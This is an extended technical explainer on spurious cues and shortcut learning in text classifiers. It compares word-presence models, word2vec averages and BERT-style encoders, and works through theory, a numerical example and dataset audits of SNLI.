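# Word features, contextual encoders and spurious shortcuts in text classification

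## Three ways to represent a text, and what a shortcut is

Text classification assigns a text one label from a fixed set. For example, a film review may be labelled positive or negative, and an online comment toxic or non-toxic. A program usually learns to do this from examples that people have labelled, by finding features of the texts that correlate with the labels. Some of these features are relevant to the right label, while others only happen to occur with it in those examples. A classifier that relies on one of the coincidental features is using what researchers call a shortcut, and it does well only while the feature and the label keep occurring together.

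The standard example of a shortcut is a director's name. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple classifier on sentences from film reviews and looked at the weight it gave each word. "Masterpiece" and "enjoyable" got large positive weights, but so did "spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so his name often appears with praise, but it doesn't describe the quality of the film under review. The surname of Steven Seagal, an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, got a larger negative weight than "failure". If Spielberg made a bad film, this classifier would still tend to score its reviews more positively because they mentioned him.

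The model's only input was which words each sentence contained, so it may have relied on names because it had no information about grammar or context. Two richer kinds of input have since become common: word2vec vectors, from 2013, and the output of pretrained networks such as BERT, from 2018. Experiments can test whether models built on them rely less on names, but this section first describes what information each input keeps from the text.

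### Words as ones and zeros

Binary word features represent a text by recording 1 for each vocabulary word that occurs in it and 0 for each that doesn't. Consider a toy vocabulary of ten words: bad, boring, film, good, is, masterpiece, not, seagal, spielberg, this. With this vocabulary, the review "This Spielberg film is good, not bad" becomes (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1). This representation is a form of bag of words, so called because it discards word order.

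Real vocabularies are longer. *Thumbs up?*, an early study of film reviews by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, used the 16,165 words that occurred at least four times in 1,400 reviews. Variants record how often each word occurs, or weight each word by how rare it is across texts (TF-IDF). This extra information doesn't always help. With a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, Pang and colleagues classified 82.9% of reviews correctly using only the presence of each word, and 72.8% using counts.

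Wang and Culotta's classifier was a logistic regression. Each word has a weight θ. The model adds up the weights of the words present and turns the sum into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_V x_V

Here x is the vector of ones and zeros and V is the size of the vocabulary (most versions add a constant to s). Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels of the training examples as closely as possible. Wang and Culotta counted a film-review word as strongly tied to a class if its weight was above 1.0. A weight of 1.0 multiplies the odds of "positive" by about 2.7, so a review that would otherwise have a 50% probability of being positive moves to 73%. The calculation does not consider why the word and the label go together.

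A word-presence model is a classifier, usually linear, trained on word presence or a close variant. It ignores word order, so "This Spielberg film is good, not bad" and "This Spielberg film is bad, not good" produce the same vector despite their opposite verdicts. Pang and colleagues found a similar problem in real reviews, where writers often set up an expectation and then contradict it, for example by praising a film's plot and actors before saying that the film fails. Most of the words in such a review suggest the wrong verdict. The researchers added pairs of adjacent words to the input to capture some context, but this did not improve accuracy.

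### One fixed vector per word

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a fast way to learn a vector for every word from unlabelled text, which became known as word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) refined the skip-gram version, in which the training program moves through a large body of text and adjusts the vectors so that each word's vector predicts the words near it. The program maximises the average of log p(w′ | w) over all pairs of a word w and a neighbour w′ within a few positions, where p grows with the dot product of a vector for w and a vector for w′. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. The vectors typically had 300 numbers each and were learned from a billion words of news.

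The simplest way to classify a whole review is to average its word vectors. For the Spielberg review, this turns seven vectors of 300 numbers into one. A linear classifier with weight vector θ then computes θ · (1/n)Σv = (1/n)Σ(θ · v), which is still a sum with one contribution per word. The average also discards word order, so the "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" reviews remain indistinguishable.

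With word vectors, words no longer have independent weights. If "superb" and "excellent" have nearby vectors, training examples containing one also shift the contribution of the other, which is useful when one of them is rare. Similarly, an association with one director's name can spread to another name with a nearby vector.

Some models that use word2vec vectors keep the word order. An LSTM processes the vectors in sequence, updating a running state, and a convolutional network applies the same small filter to every short run of words. In both, the input vector for "good" is the same whatever words surround it.

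### Vectors that depend on context

A contextual encoder represents each word with a vector that depends on the words around it. BERT, built at Google (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), splits a text into words and pieces of words and passes their vectors through 12 layers (24 in the large version). In every layer, each word's vector takes in information from all the other words on both sides, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors. The result is one vector of 768 numbers per word. The vector for "good" in "good, not bad" differs from the vector for "good" in "bad, not good", so a classifier can give the two reviews different labels.

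The network learns the values of its 110 million parameters in two stages. Pretraining, the first stage, needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces at random, and the network has to predict the originals from the rest of the text. Given "This Spielberg film is ___, not bad", a good guess depends on the words after the gap. The program replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a blank marker and leaves the rest unchanged or swaps in a random word, because the network won't see blanks when it is used later. The training text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. BERT also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the source text.

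To fine-tune the pretrained BERT encoder, Devlin and colleagues put a special marker in front of every text, feed the marker's final vector into one new output layer, and train the entire network on labelled examples for a few passes. Freezing the encoder and training only the output layer takes less compute and amounts to logistic regression on BERT's vectors.

DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to imitate BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, initialised it with every other layer of BERT and trained it on masked-word prediction with the same text. Their main addition was to train it to match the full set of probabilities that BERT assigned to candidate words, as well as to predict the correct word. For a gap after "the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to "story" and "world".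 Those small probabilities carry information that the correct word alone does not. A third term in the training objective aligned the two networks' internal vectors.

DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT and kept 97% of BERT's score on a standard set of language tasks. It classified 92.82% of film reviews correctly, compared with 93.46% for BERT. Despite these similar scores, the two networks may still use different features. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), reports that compressed encoders are markedly less robust than the originals, so a result for DistilBERT may not hold for BERT.

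### Genuine cues, spurious cues and shortcuts

A cue is any feature of a text that has a statistical association with a label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) notes that the term "spurious correlation" is often used without a formal definition, but Wang and Culotta offer a workable test, which is whether the cue would help to determine the label, all else being equal. Replacing "masterpiece" with "mess" in a review can change the correct label, so "masterpiece" is a genuine cue. The correct label does not change when "Spielberg" is replaced with another director's name, so the name is a spurious cue. The correct label is the one a careful reader would give, and people can apply the test before anyone has trained a model. Wang and Culotta aimed to train a second classifier to make this judgement automatically, and their two annotators agreed on 96% of words.

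Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, express the test as the probability that the label changes when another word that fits replaces the one being tested. For the film title "Titanic" in a review, this probability is almost always zero, but it isn't in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Because the probability depends on context, a judgment about a cue is an average over the contexts where it occurs.

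The word "not" is harder to classify. Joshi and colleagues call it spurious too, because it never determines the label by itself, though they stress that a model has to use it. By the all-else-equal test, "not" is a genuine cue, since deleting it can flip the label. A model that predicts "negative" whenever "not" appears is flawed because it neglects the surrounding words. Making that model ignore "not" would make it worse, whereas making it ignore "Spielberg" would lose nothing important.

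So "lexical" and "spurious" are separate properties. Wang and Culotta's annotators judged 174 of 264 top-weighted words in the film-review classifier to be genuine. Researchers disagree about whether any single word should predict a label in a well-made dataset, but for sentiment it would be odd if "boring" didn't. Spurious cues also need not be words. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) list formal or casual style, a particular author's style, and the mention of a side topic, such as a beer's smell in a review that should rate how it feels in the mouth.

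A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious cue and fails when the association between cue and label changes. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of stars and moons in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In their training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A small network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed.

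### Why a good test score can hide a shortcut

Developers normally set aside a random part of their labelled data for testing. Such a test is in-distribution, meaning its examples come from the same source as the training data, so accidental associations in the training data also hold in the test data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test reviews mention Spielberg and 18 of those are positive. A model that calls all 20 positive makes two mistakes, which lowers its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and it may beat a model that ignores the name. If his next film flops and 18 of the 20 reviews that mention him are negative, the same rule makes 18 mistakes. Developers would see this difference only by testing on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source, and even then the 16 extra mistakes would lower accuracy over 1,000 reviews by only 1.6 points.

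A recent experiment has the same structure but uses a contextual encoder instead of word counts. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, inserted actors' names into 5% of a set of film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones, and trained an output layer on a frozen DistilBERT. Accuracy was 75.5% on in-distribution data and 75.9% on untouched reviews, so the shortcut was not visible in either figure. When every test review contained a name that agreed with its label, accuracy rose to 87.0%; when the names conflicted with the labels, it fell to 57.4%. Context-dependent vectors did not prevent the shortcut here, but because the encoder was frozen, the result doesn't show what full fine-tuning would do. The names also may not have been neutral to begin with, since DistilBERT could have picked up associations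 with both actors in pretraining.

### What a model can represent, prefers and depends on

Arguments about whether BERT "understands" more than a bag of words tend to conflate several questions with different answers. One is what a model can represent. BERT can distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", which a word-presence model cannot do. But training may not find a better rule even when the model can represent it.

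When more than one rule fits the training data, finding out which one a model prefers requires a separate experiment. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran one on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised pretraining recipe. They built training sets in which a grammatical rule and a superficial rule gave identical labels. In one set, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical rule) and also had "the" before "a" (the superficial rule). In the test sentences, the two rules gave opposite labels. Networks pretrained on relatively little text could learn grammatical rules well when no other rule fitted, but strongly favoured the superficial rule when both did. The standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity.

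The data and the model's internal vectors are not enough by themselves to show what a trained model's predictions depend on. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In a widely used dataset, having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by ten. But neither BERT nor RoBERTa exploited that pattern.

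A network's vectors can also contain information that its predictions don't use. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover a property from a model's vectors, and take success as a sign that the property matters. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by erasing a property from the vectors and checking whether the predictions changed. It found that the predictions did not necessarily depend on the properties a probe could easily recover. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) still starts from this distinction between containing information and using it. So finding "this review mentions a famous director" in BERT's vectors with a probe does not show that BERT uses the mention as a shortcut.

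Researchers have studied these questions by making mathematical arguments and auditing datasets. They have also edited texts to change the correct label, planted cues, measured accuracy on examples where a cue misleads, used data from naturally different sources, and inspected the model's internals.

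## Theory: what word-presence models must do and why deeper models may do the same

A word-presence model stores one weight for each vocabulary word and uses it in every text that contains the word. If "good" has a weight of 1.5, it adds 1.5 to the scores of both "a good film" and "not a good film". The model has to predict from surface words because its input contains nothing else, but it doesn't have to use the spurious ones. It can give "spielberg" a weight of zero, and Wang and Culotta forced the equivalent by deleting probably spurious words from the vocabulary.

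Without a penalty on the weights, logistic regression stops adjusting a word's weight when the predicted probabilities of "positive", added up over the training texts that contain the word, equal the number of those texts that are positive. This follows from setting the derivative of the log loss to zero. Suppose 18 of 20 reviews that mention Spielberg are positive. If the other words already give those reviews probabilities that add up to 18, the name's weight is zero. If they add up to only 16, the weight rises until the total is 18. A spurious cue therefore gets weight to the extent that the combined weights of the other words fail to account for the labels.

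Adding up is a real restriction, as negation shows. Suppose a model should call "good" and "not bad" positive, and "bad" and "not good" negative. With a constant b and weights g, d and n for "good", "bad" and "not", it needs

b + g > 0 and b + d + n > 0

b + d < 0 and b + g + n < 0

The first line implies that 2b + g + d + n is above zero, and the second implies that it is below zero, so no weights satisfy both. This pattern, in which two inputs matter only in combination, is called exclusive or (XOR). The four texts differ in which words they contain, so word order isn't the obstacle. A classifier that could give a weight to "not" and "bad" occurring together would get all four right from the same ones and zeros.

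### Averaged word vectors are still a sum

A linear classifier on averaged word2vec vectors also adds up one contribution per word, so it has the same restriction and cannot solve the negation problem either. If eᵢ is the fixed vector of word i and w is the classifier's weight vector, each occurrence of the word in a text of n words adds (w · eᵢ)/n to the score. A name in a ten-word sentence therefore counts ten times as much as the same name in a hundred-word review.

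The same algebra applies to fastText, which also averages word vectors but learns them from labelled texts together with the classifier. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) shows that any fastText model for N classes has an exact equivalent with N numbers per word, so longer vectors cannot make fastText more accurate. Still, *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), which introduced fastText, reports results on par with the deep networks of the time on ordinary tests for several tasks. It also questions whether sentiment analysis is the right problem for showing what deep networks can do.

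With word2vec, the vectors are fixed before the classifier sees any labels, which makes it less flexible than a word-presence model. Pang and colleagues' 16,165 words had 16,165 independent weights. With 300-number vectors, all of those weights have to come from the 300 numbers in w. Words with similar vectors get similar weights, because

|w · eᵢ − w · eⱼ| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

An association can spread this way from one director's name to others. Training on a positive review that mentions Spielberg moves w towards the vector for "spielberg", which also raises the scores of names with similar vectors, even if those names never occur in the training reviews. A word-presence model would leave their scores at zero.

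This sharing can also weaken a shortcut. If the vectors for "spielberg" and "seagal" are close together, the classifier can only give the names opposite weights by making w large, which early stopping or a penalty on large weights discourages. So averaged word2vec vectors should help the classifier generalize a cue that similar words share, but make it harder to use a cue that separates them. The algebra doesn't establish which kind of cue is more common in real data.

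### What a hidden layer, a convolution or an LSTM adds

A hidden layer computes many weighted sums of its input and passes each through a nonlinear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One ReLU unit can respond to "not" and "good" together but to neither alone, so a network with a hidden layer can in principle solve the negation problem, whether its input is ones and zeros or an average of vectors. The network still can't distinguish "good, not bad" from "bad, not good", because both contain the same words.

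A convolutional network with a filter covering two words at a time can respond to "not bad" as a phrase, but a filter that short misses "not at all bad". An LSTM can carry "not" forward in its running state until it reaches an adjective, and a contextual encoder can relate the two words at a greater distance.

All of these networks can also closely approximate a plain sum of word weights. Their extra capacity only expands the set of rules they can learn, so an LSTM or BERT can use a name as a cue just as logistic regression can.

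### A worked example

How much a spurious cue harms an additive model depends on how reliable the genuine words are. In a hypothetical set of reviews, half are positive, and each contains one sentiment word ("good" or "bad") and one famous name (Spielberg or Seagal). The sentiment word matches the label in 90% of reviews, and in the other 10% a "not" reverses it. The name matches the label in 80%, with Spielberg usually in positive reviews and Seagal in negative ones. Among reviews with the same label, the name is unrelated to the sentiment word.

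Because of that independence, the best-fitting weight for each word is the log-odds that it predicts the label correctly. This is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20 for the sentiment word and ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39 for the name. The weights are positive for "good" and "Spielberg" and negative for "bad" and "Seagal". "Not" gets a weight of zero because it is equally common in positive and negative reviews.

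When the name and the sentiment word disagree, the sentiment word wins by 0.81. A review with "good" and "Seagal" gets a 69% probability of being positive, compared with 97% for "good" and "Spielberg". The name changes the model's confidence but never its verdict, and accuracy stays at 90% even if the names later become uninformative. (In a review without any sentiment word, the name would decide alone.)

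If the name matches the label 95% of the time, its weight is ln 19 = 2.94, and the model follows the name in every review. Enough weaker cues can also outweigh the sentiment word. Two independent 80% cues, such as a director and a studio, have a combined weight of 2.77, so they determine the prediction whenever they agree. In training, both are right in 64% of reviews and both are wrong in 4%. In the remaining 32% they cancel out and the model follows the sentiment word, which is right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 92.8%. Once the cues become uninformative, they agree in half the reviews and are right in half of those, so accuracy falls to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%.

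| Model and cues | Accuracy in training | Accuracy once the cues are uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, one 80% cue | 90% | 90% |
| Additive, one 95% cue | 95% | 50% |
| Additive, two independent 80% cues | 92.8% | 70% |
| Reads "not" with the sentiment word | 100% | 100% |

A developer who compared additive models by in-distribution accuracy would choose the one with two cues over one that used only the sentiment words, gaining 2.8 points of accuracy now but losing 20 if the association disappeared. Weaker cues can also outweigh the sentiment word. Three 70% cues or six 60% cues are enough when they all point the same way, and a real review contains dozens of words. The cues must be independent, though. An actor who appears in all of one director's films, and in no others, adds no information beyond the director's name.

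The model in the last row can ignore the names because the sentiment word and "not" together determine the label. The additive model cannot account for the 10% of reviews with a negation, and the names partly make up for this. The restriction to sums therefore does lead a word-presence model to use spurious cues here, but only because its genuine cues are incomplete.

### The first steps of training count words

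A network that can account for "not" will not necessarily learn to, partly because early training can look a lot like word counting. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) analyses a small text classifier built on attention, the operation BERT uses to mix information between words. It defines the signed frequency α of a word as its number of occurrences in positive texts minus its number in negative texts, divided by the total number of words in the dataset. After one step of gradient descent from random starting values, each word's vector has moved along the direction that the output layer reads, by an amount proportional to α (plus a small error).

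In the worked example, with reviews of T words each, α is 0.40/T for "good", 0.30/T for "Spielberg" and zero for "not". The first step therefore moves "Spielberg" three quarters as far as "good" and doesn't move "not", which is an irrelevant word by Wu and colleagues' definition.

Wu and colleagues' proof covers a single attention layer in which a classification marker attends to the words but the words don't attend to each other. The output is a weighted average whose sign depends only on a sum with one fixed contribution per word, so this model can't learn negation. A model with more layers could, but when Wu and colleagues trained a two-layer attention model to convergence on IMDB and Yelp reviews, the word vectors still followed the words' frequencies in positive and negative texts. The model may also have used some context, but the analysis didn't test for that.

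### Simplicity bias

Neural networks often learn a simple rule even when they have the capacity to learn a better one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes this tendency precise by measuring a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A linear feature needs only one cut, between low and high values. In a "5-slab" feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

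Their main synthetic dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 five-slab, each of which completely determined the label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples to break its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance. Shuffling all the slab features made no difference, even when a wide fully connected network had 249 of them to use. The networks did have the capacity to learn the slab features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear feature was removed.

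In a harder version, the linear feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each of the other features, now 7-slab, could still classify all of them. Fully connected networks kept relying on the linear feature alone and got about 95% of test examples right. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training data, so they had presumably memorised most of the examples there that the linear feature misclassified.

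Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, on data with one linear and one 3-slab feature. Gradient descent makes the weights on the linear feature roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs. The slab weights hardly move from their random starting values.

These features were numeric, but the comparison with text is fairly direct. A single cut on the presence of a name can predict a label, but no single cut can solve negation, which has the XOR pattern.

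### Availability and predictivity

The number of cuts is only one measure of how easy a feature is. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They generated data from two hidden features, a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually right less often. They made the shortcut more available by scaling it up in the input, or made the core feature less available by passing it through extra random nonlinear layers. They measured each trained model's bias as its reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the statistically optimal classifier, which also makes some use of the shortcut.

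When a shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger in the input, deep networks relied on it more than the optimal classifier did, and adding layers increased this bias. Linear models were nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues support this result with a theory of very wide two-layer networks, in which a ReLU network favours the more available of two equally predictive features and a linear network doesn't. The proof uses several approximations and is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. For text, the theory suggests that networks will tend to favour a single word such as "spielberg" over a meaning they have to assemble from several words. Experiments with planted cues use a measure of how easy a feature is to pick up, called extractability.

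It would be a mistake to conclude that linear models are safe. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that linear networks also favour a shortcut feature if most of the training examples have it. They modelled the data as clusters and derived the weight that a linear network ends up giving to the direction of each cluster (up to a sign for the label):

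weight = πm / (σ² + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² is the average variance within clusters. The formula assumes squared-error loss and centres at right angles to each other. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47 and one holding 5% gets 0.09. If σ² is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the imbalance matters mainly when examples in the same cluster differ a lot, as reviews that share a label and a director surely do.

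The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. Hermann and colleagues asked whether a linear model uses a shortcut more than the data's statistics justify, while Lim and colleagues asked how much it uses one. The additive model in the worked example follows a 95% cue in every review, but it isn't biased in Hermann and colleagues' sense.

A common explanation of shortcut learning is that training keeps widening the margin by which examples are classified correctly. Lim and colleagues also found in their analysis that the preference for the dominant feature could persist when they penalised large margins, so margins can't be the only cause.

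### How long a shortcut lasts

Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the complex features. Later work suggests that whether networks learn them depends on how many exceptions the data contains and how long training lasts. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on an unlimited stream of artificial examples. Simpler or stronger spurious features delayed learning of the core feature, sometimes greatly, but even a spurious feature with a strength of 0.99 didn't prevent it. When data was limited, the delay lowered accuracy. The networks also kept the spurious feature, in a separate group of hidden units, after learning the core one.

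In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) explained why in a setting close to the worked example. The label is the XOR of two inputs, which can stand for the sentiment word and "not". A third input agrees with the label except in a fraction λ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each batch of examples.

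The network learns the cue first because neither XOR input is associated with the label on its own. At the start of training there is hardly any gradient towards the XOR rule, while the gradient towards the cue is large and the cue's weights grow exponentially. Learning the cue then slows the learning of XOR, because examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence contribute almost nothing to further updates. Once the network uses the cue to classify the majority correctly, only the exceptions, where the cue disagrees with the label, still contribute a strong gradient towards XOR. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that when the network has seen enough data to have learned XOR had there been no cue, it is right on nearly all examples where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on nearly all the exceptions. Their proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards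 zero as the number of inputs grows.

When the share was fixed and large enough in their simulations with 100 inputs, several hidden units did learn the XOR rule after around 500 steps, while others kept the cue. A simplified calculation for a single unit shows roughly how long this takes. Before the XOR rule emerges, the cue's contribution to the score settles at ln((1 − λ)/λ), which for an 80% cue is 1.39, the same as in the additive model. The XOR rule then grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). From a starting strength of 0.01, it overtakes an 80% cue after about 11 units of training time, a 95% cue after 18 and a 99% cue after 59.

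Real reviews are probably easier to learn from than the XOR model, in which half of the sentiment words are reversed, so "good" by itself doesn't help predict the label. In the worked example, only 10% are reversed, and a network would learn "good" and "bad" from the first steps. Only the correction for "not" would take longer to learn, and until the network learned it, the names would help with those 10% of reviews, just as they do in a word-presence model.

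The training algorithm also affects what a model learns. Most of this theory assumes plain gradient descent or SGD, but text models usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a small ReLU network, gradient descent learns a straight boundary, while a simplified form of Adam learns a bent one that is closer to the optimum. They also trained models on images of digits with a coloured patch as the cue, then reversed the colours at test time. Models trained with Adam classified 86% of the images correctly, compared with 66.6% for SGD. Adam also did better on the hardest subgroups of two text datasets.

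Adam reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. On images that paired a digit (the cue) with a vehicle (the core feature), accuracy on the worst subgroup was 14% with Adam and 1% with SGD. Shah and colleagues had also found extreme simplicity bias with several optimisers.

Batch size may also affect whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) concludes that gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, whereas SGD on small batches favours core features. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, SGD favours the shortcut, but the batches are so large that random differences between them have little effect. The game-theory result depends on those differences, so the two results need not conflict.

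### What masked-word pretraining could change

The training results above are for models that start from random weights, whereas a fine-tuned encoder starts from pretrained weights. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that pretraining can protect a model from simplicity bias, because learning to predict hidden words produces a feature that depends on the context but is as easy to use as the spurious cue.

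In the worked example, suppose a network is trained to predict the hidden name in a review from the rest of the text. Positive reviews mention Spielberg 80% of the time and negative reviews 20%, so the best predicted probability for "Spielberg" is 0.8 when the rest of the review contains "good" or "not bad", and 0.2 when it contains "bad" or "not good". The network can only make these predictions if it takes account of "not". A classifier can then recover the label perfectly by checking whether the predicted probability is above 0.5.

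Chiang's formal version divides a text into a spurious feature X₁, such as the name, and the remaining context X₂. It assumes that X₁ predicts the label Y well but imperfectly, that X₂ determines Y completely, and that the pretrained network predicts X₁ from X₂ perfectly. Π stands for that prediction, the conditional probability P(X₁ | X₂). The first theorem is

I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Π already contains everything that the context reveals about the name. Given Π, the name therefore provides no further information about the context, nor about the label, which depends only on the context.

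An informative feature is little help if it is hard to learn from. Chiang's second theorem shows that a procedure based on counting and averaging can learn a linear classifier from Π. The classifier's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n examples, the same rate as for a classifier trained on X₁, and its final loss is no higher. In the worked example, the classifier trained on Π gives the correct label a probability of 0.68 in every review, for an average log loss of 0.39. A classifier that sees only the name gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 in most reviews and 0.2 in the rest, for an average log loss of 0.50.

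Two further theorems relax the assumption that the context determines the label. The first inequality still holds if the context influences both the cue and the label. If instead the label influences both the cue and the context, and the cue's distribution differs enough between labels, Π is as informative about the label as the whole context.

Chiang tested the idea on toy data in which one of d symbols determined the label and a two-valued cue usually agreed with it. All the networks were linear, and Chiang counted the training steps they needed to reach and hold 100% accuracy. With 500 symbols and a cue that was right 96% of the time, a one-layer network needed 11,127 steps on average, compared with 576 when the cue was useless. A two-layer network needed 1,953 steps, or 857 if its first layer had been pretrained to predict the cue from the symbol. With 50 symbols, pretraining helped much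 less, reducing the count from 691 steps to 614. Every network eventually reached 100% accuracy, so these results show that pretraining shortens the time a network spends relying on the cue. The experiments don't involve combining words, since each context was a single symbol.

The experiments on real text compared ways of pretraining a BERT-sized network on the task's own training texts. For hate speech detection, the spurious cues were inoffensive mentions of minority groups, such as "gay" or "black", and Chiang selected the data so that every hateful training example contained one. Chiang then measured how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless texts with such a mention.

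| Pretraining | Harmless texts with a group mention wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Ordinary random masking | 25.1% |
| Random masking, with some randomly chosen words left visible | 25.7% |
| Random masking, but group mentions always left visible | 32.5% |
| Group mentions replaced by an "unknown" marker | 21.7% |

The third and fourth rows hide the same expected number of words, so the 6.8-point difference between them is the best estimate of how much predicting the cue contributes, and it supports the theory. But pretraining that never hid a group mention had already lowered the rate by 13.8 points, so about two thirds of the benefit came from something the theory doesn't cover. Results were similar for recognising names of people, places and organisations. On names absent from the training data, the score (F1, which combines missed names and false alarms) was 38.7 without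 pretraining, 53.2 with pretraining that never involved predicting names, and 56.5 with pretraining that sometimes did.

Chiang acknowledges three gaps in this argument. The second theorem shows that an easy way of learning from Π exists, but not that a deep network will find it. Fine-tuning also doesn't use Π directly. The network sees the whole text, and Chiang only conjectures that its output still contains the information in Π. Finally, pretraining hides every kind of word, not only the spurious ones. When it hides "good" in the worked example, the name helps to predict the missing word, so the network also learns a feature that depends on the spurious cue. The theorems don't rule out fine-tuning using that feature instead.

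The argument also requires the cue to be associated with the label in the pretraining texts, as it was in Chiang's experiments. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia, where a director's name may have little to do with whether the surrounding words are favourable. If so, the prediction for a hidden name carries little information about a review's verdict, and the protection would have to come from further pretraining on the reviews themselves. Chiang's theory would help explain that practice.

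## What word counts and incomplete inputs reveal about a dataset

In the worked example, the reliability of each name was known. With a real dataset, developers have to measure such associations. The simplest way is to count how often each word occurs with each label. They can also train a classifier on only part of each example to see whether that part predicts a label it shouldn't determine.

Many of these audits concern natural language inference, especially a dataset called SNLI. To build it, crowd workers read the caption of a photograph (the premise) and wrote three sentences (hypotheses): one that had to be true given the caption (labeled entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that couldn't be true (contradiction). A later dataset, MultiNLI, follows the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

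### A significance test for single words

In SNLI's training data, 2,368 of the pairs that contain "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not, according to Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, measure the strength of the evidence for such an association with a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

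Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share to expect if the word and the label are unrelated. SNLI has three about equally common labels, so p₀ is 1/3. For "nobody" and contradiction, n is 2,381 and p̂ is 0.9945, which gives

z = (0.9945 − 0.3333) / 0.00966 ≈ 68

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words. Even after a strict correction for that many tests, a z of about 5 is enough for significance.

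Earlier audits ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which in a balanced dataset is the same as ranking them by p̂ alone. By that measure, a word that occurs once, in a contradiction, ranks slightly above "nobody", although its z is only 1.4. With the z-statistic, a word that occurs 10,000 times crosses the threshold if 36% of its occurrences have the same label. This is why very common words have the highest z-statistics for some labels in SNLI, such as "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment.

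A word can have a high z and still add little to a classifier's accuracy. "Nobody" occurs in 0.4% of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs, so a classifier that labeled all of those pairs as contradictions and guessed on the rest would gain only 0.3 percentage points over guessing on every pair.

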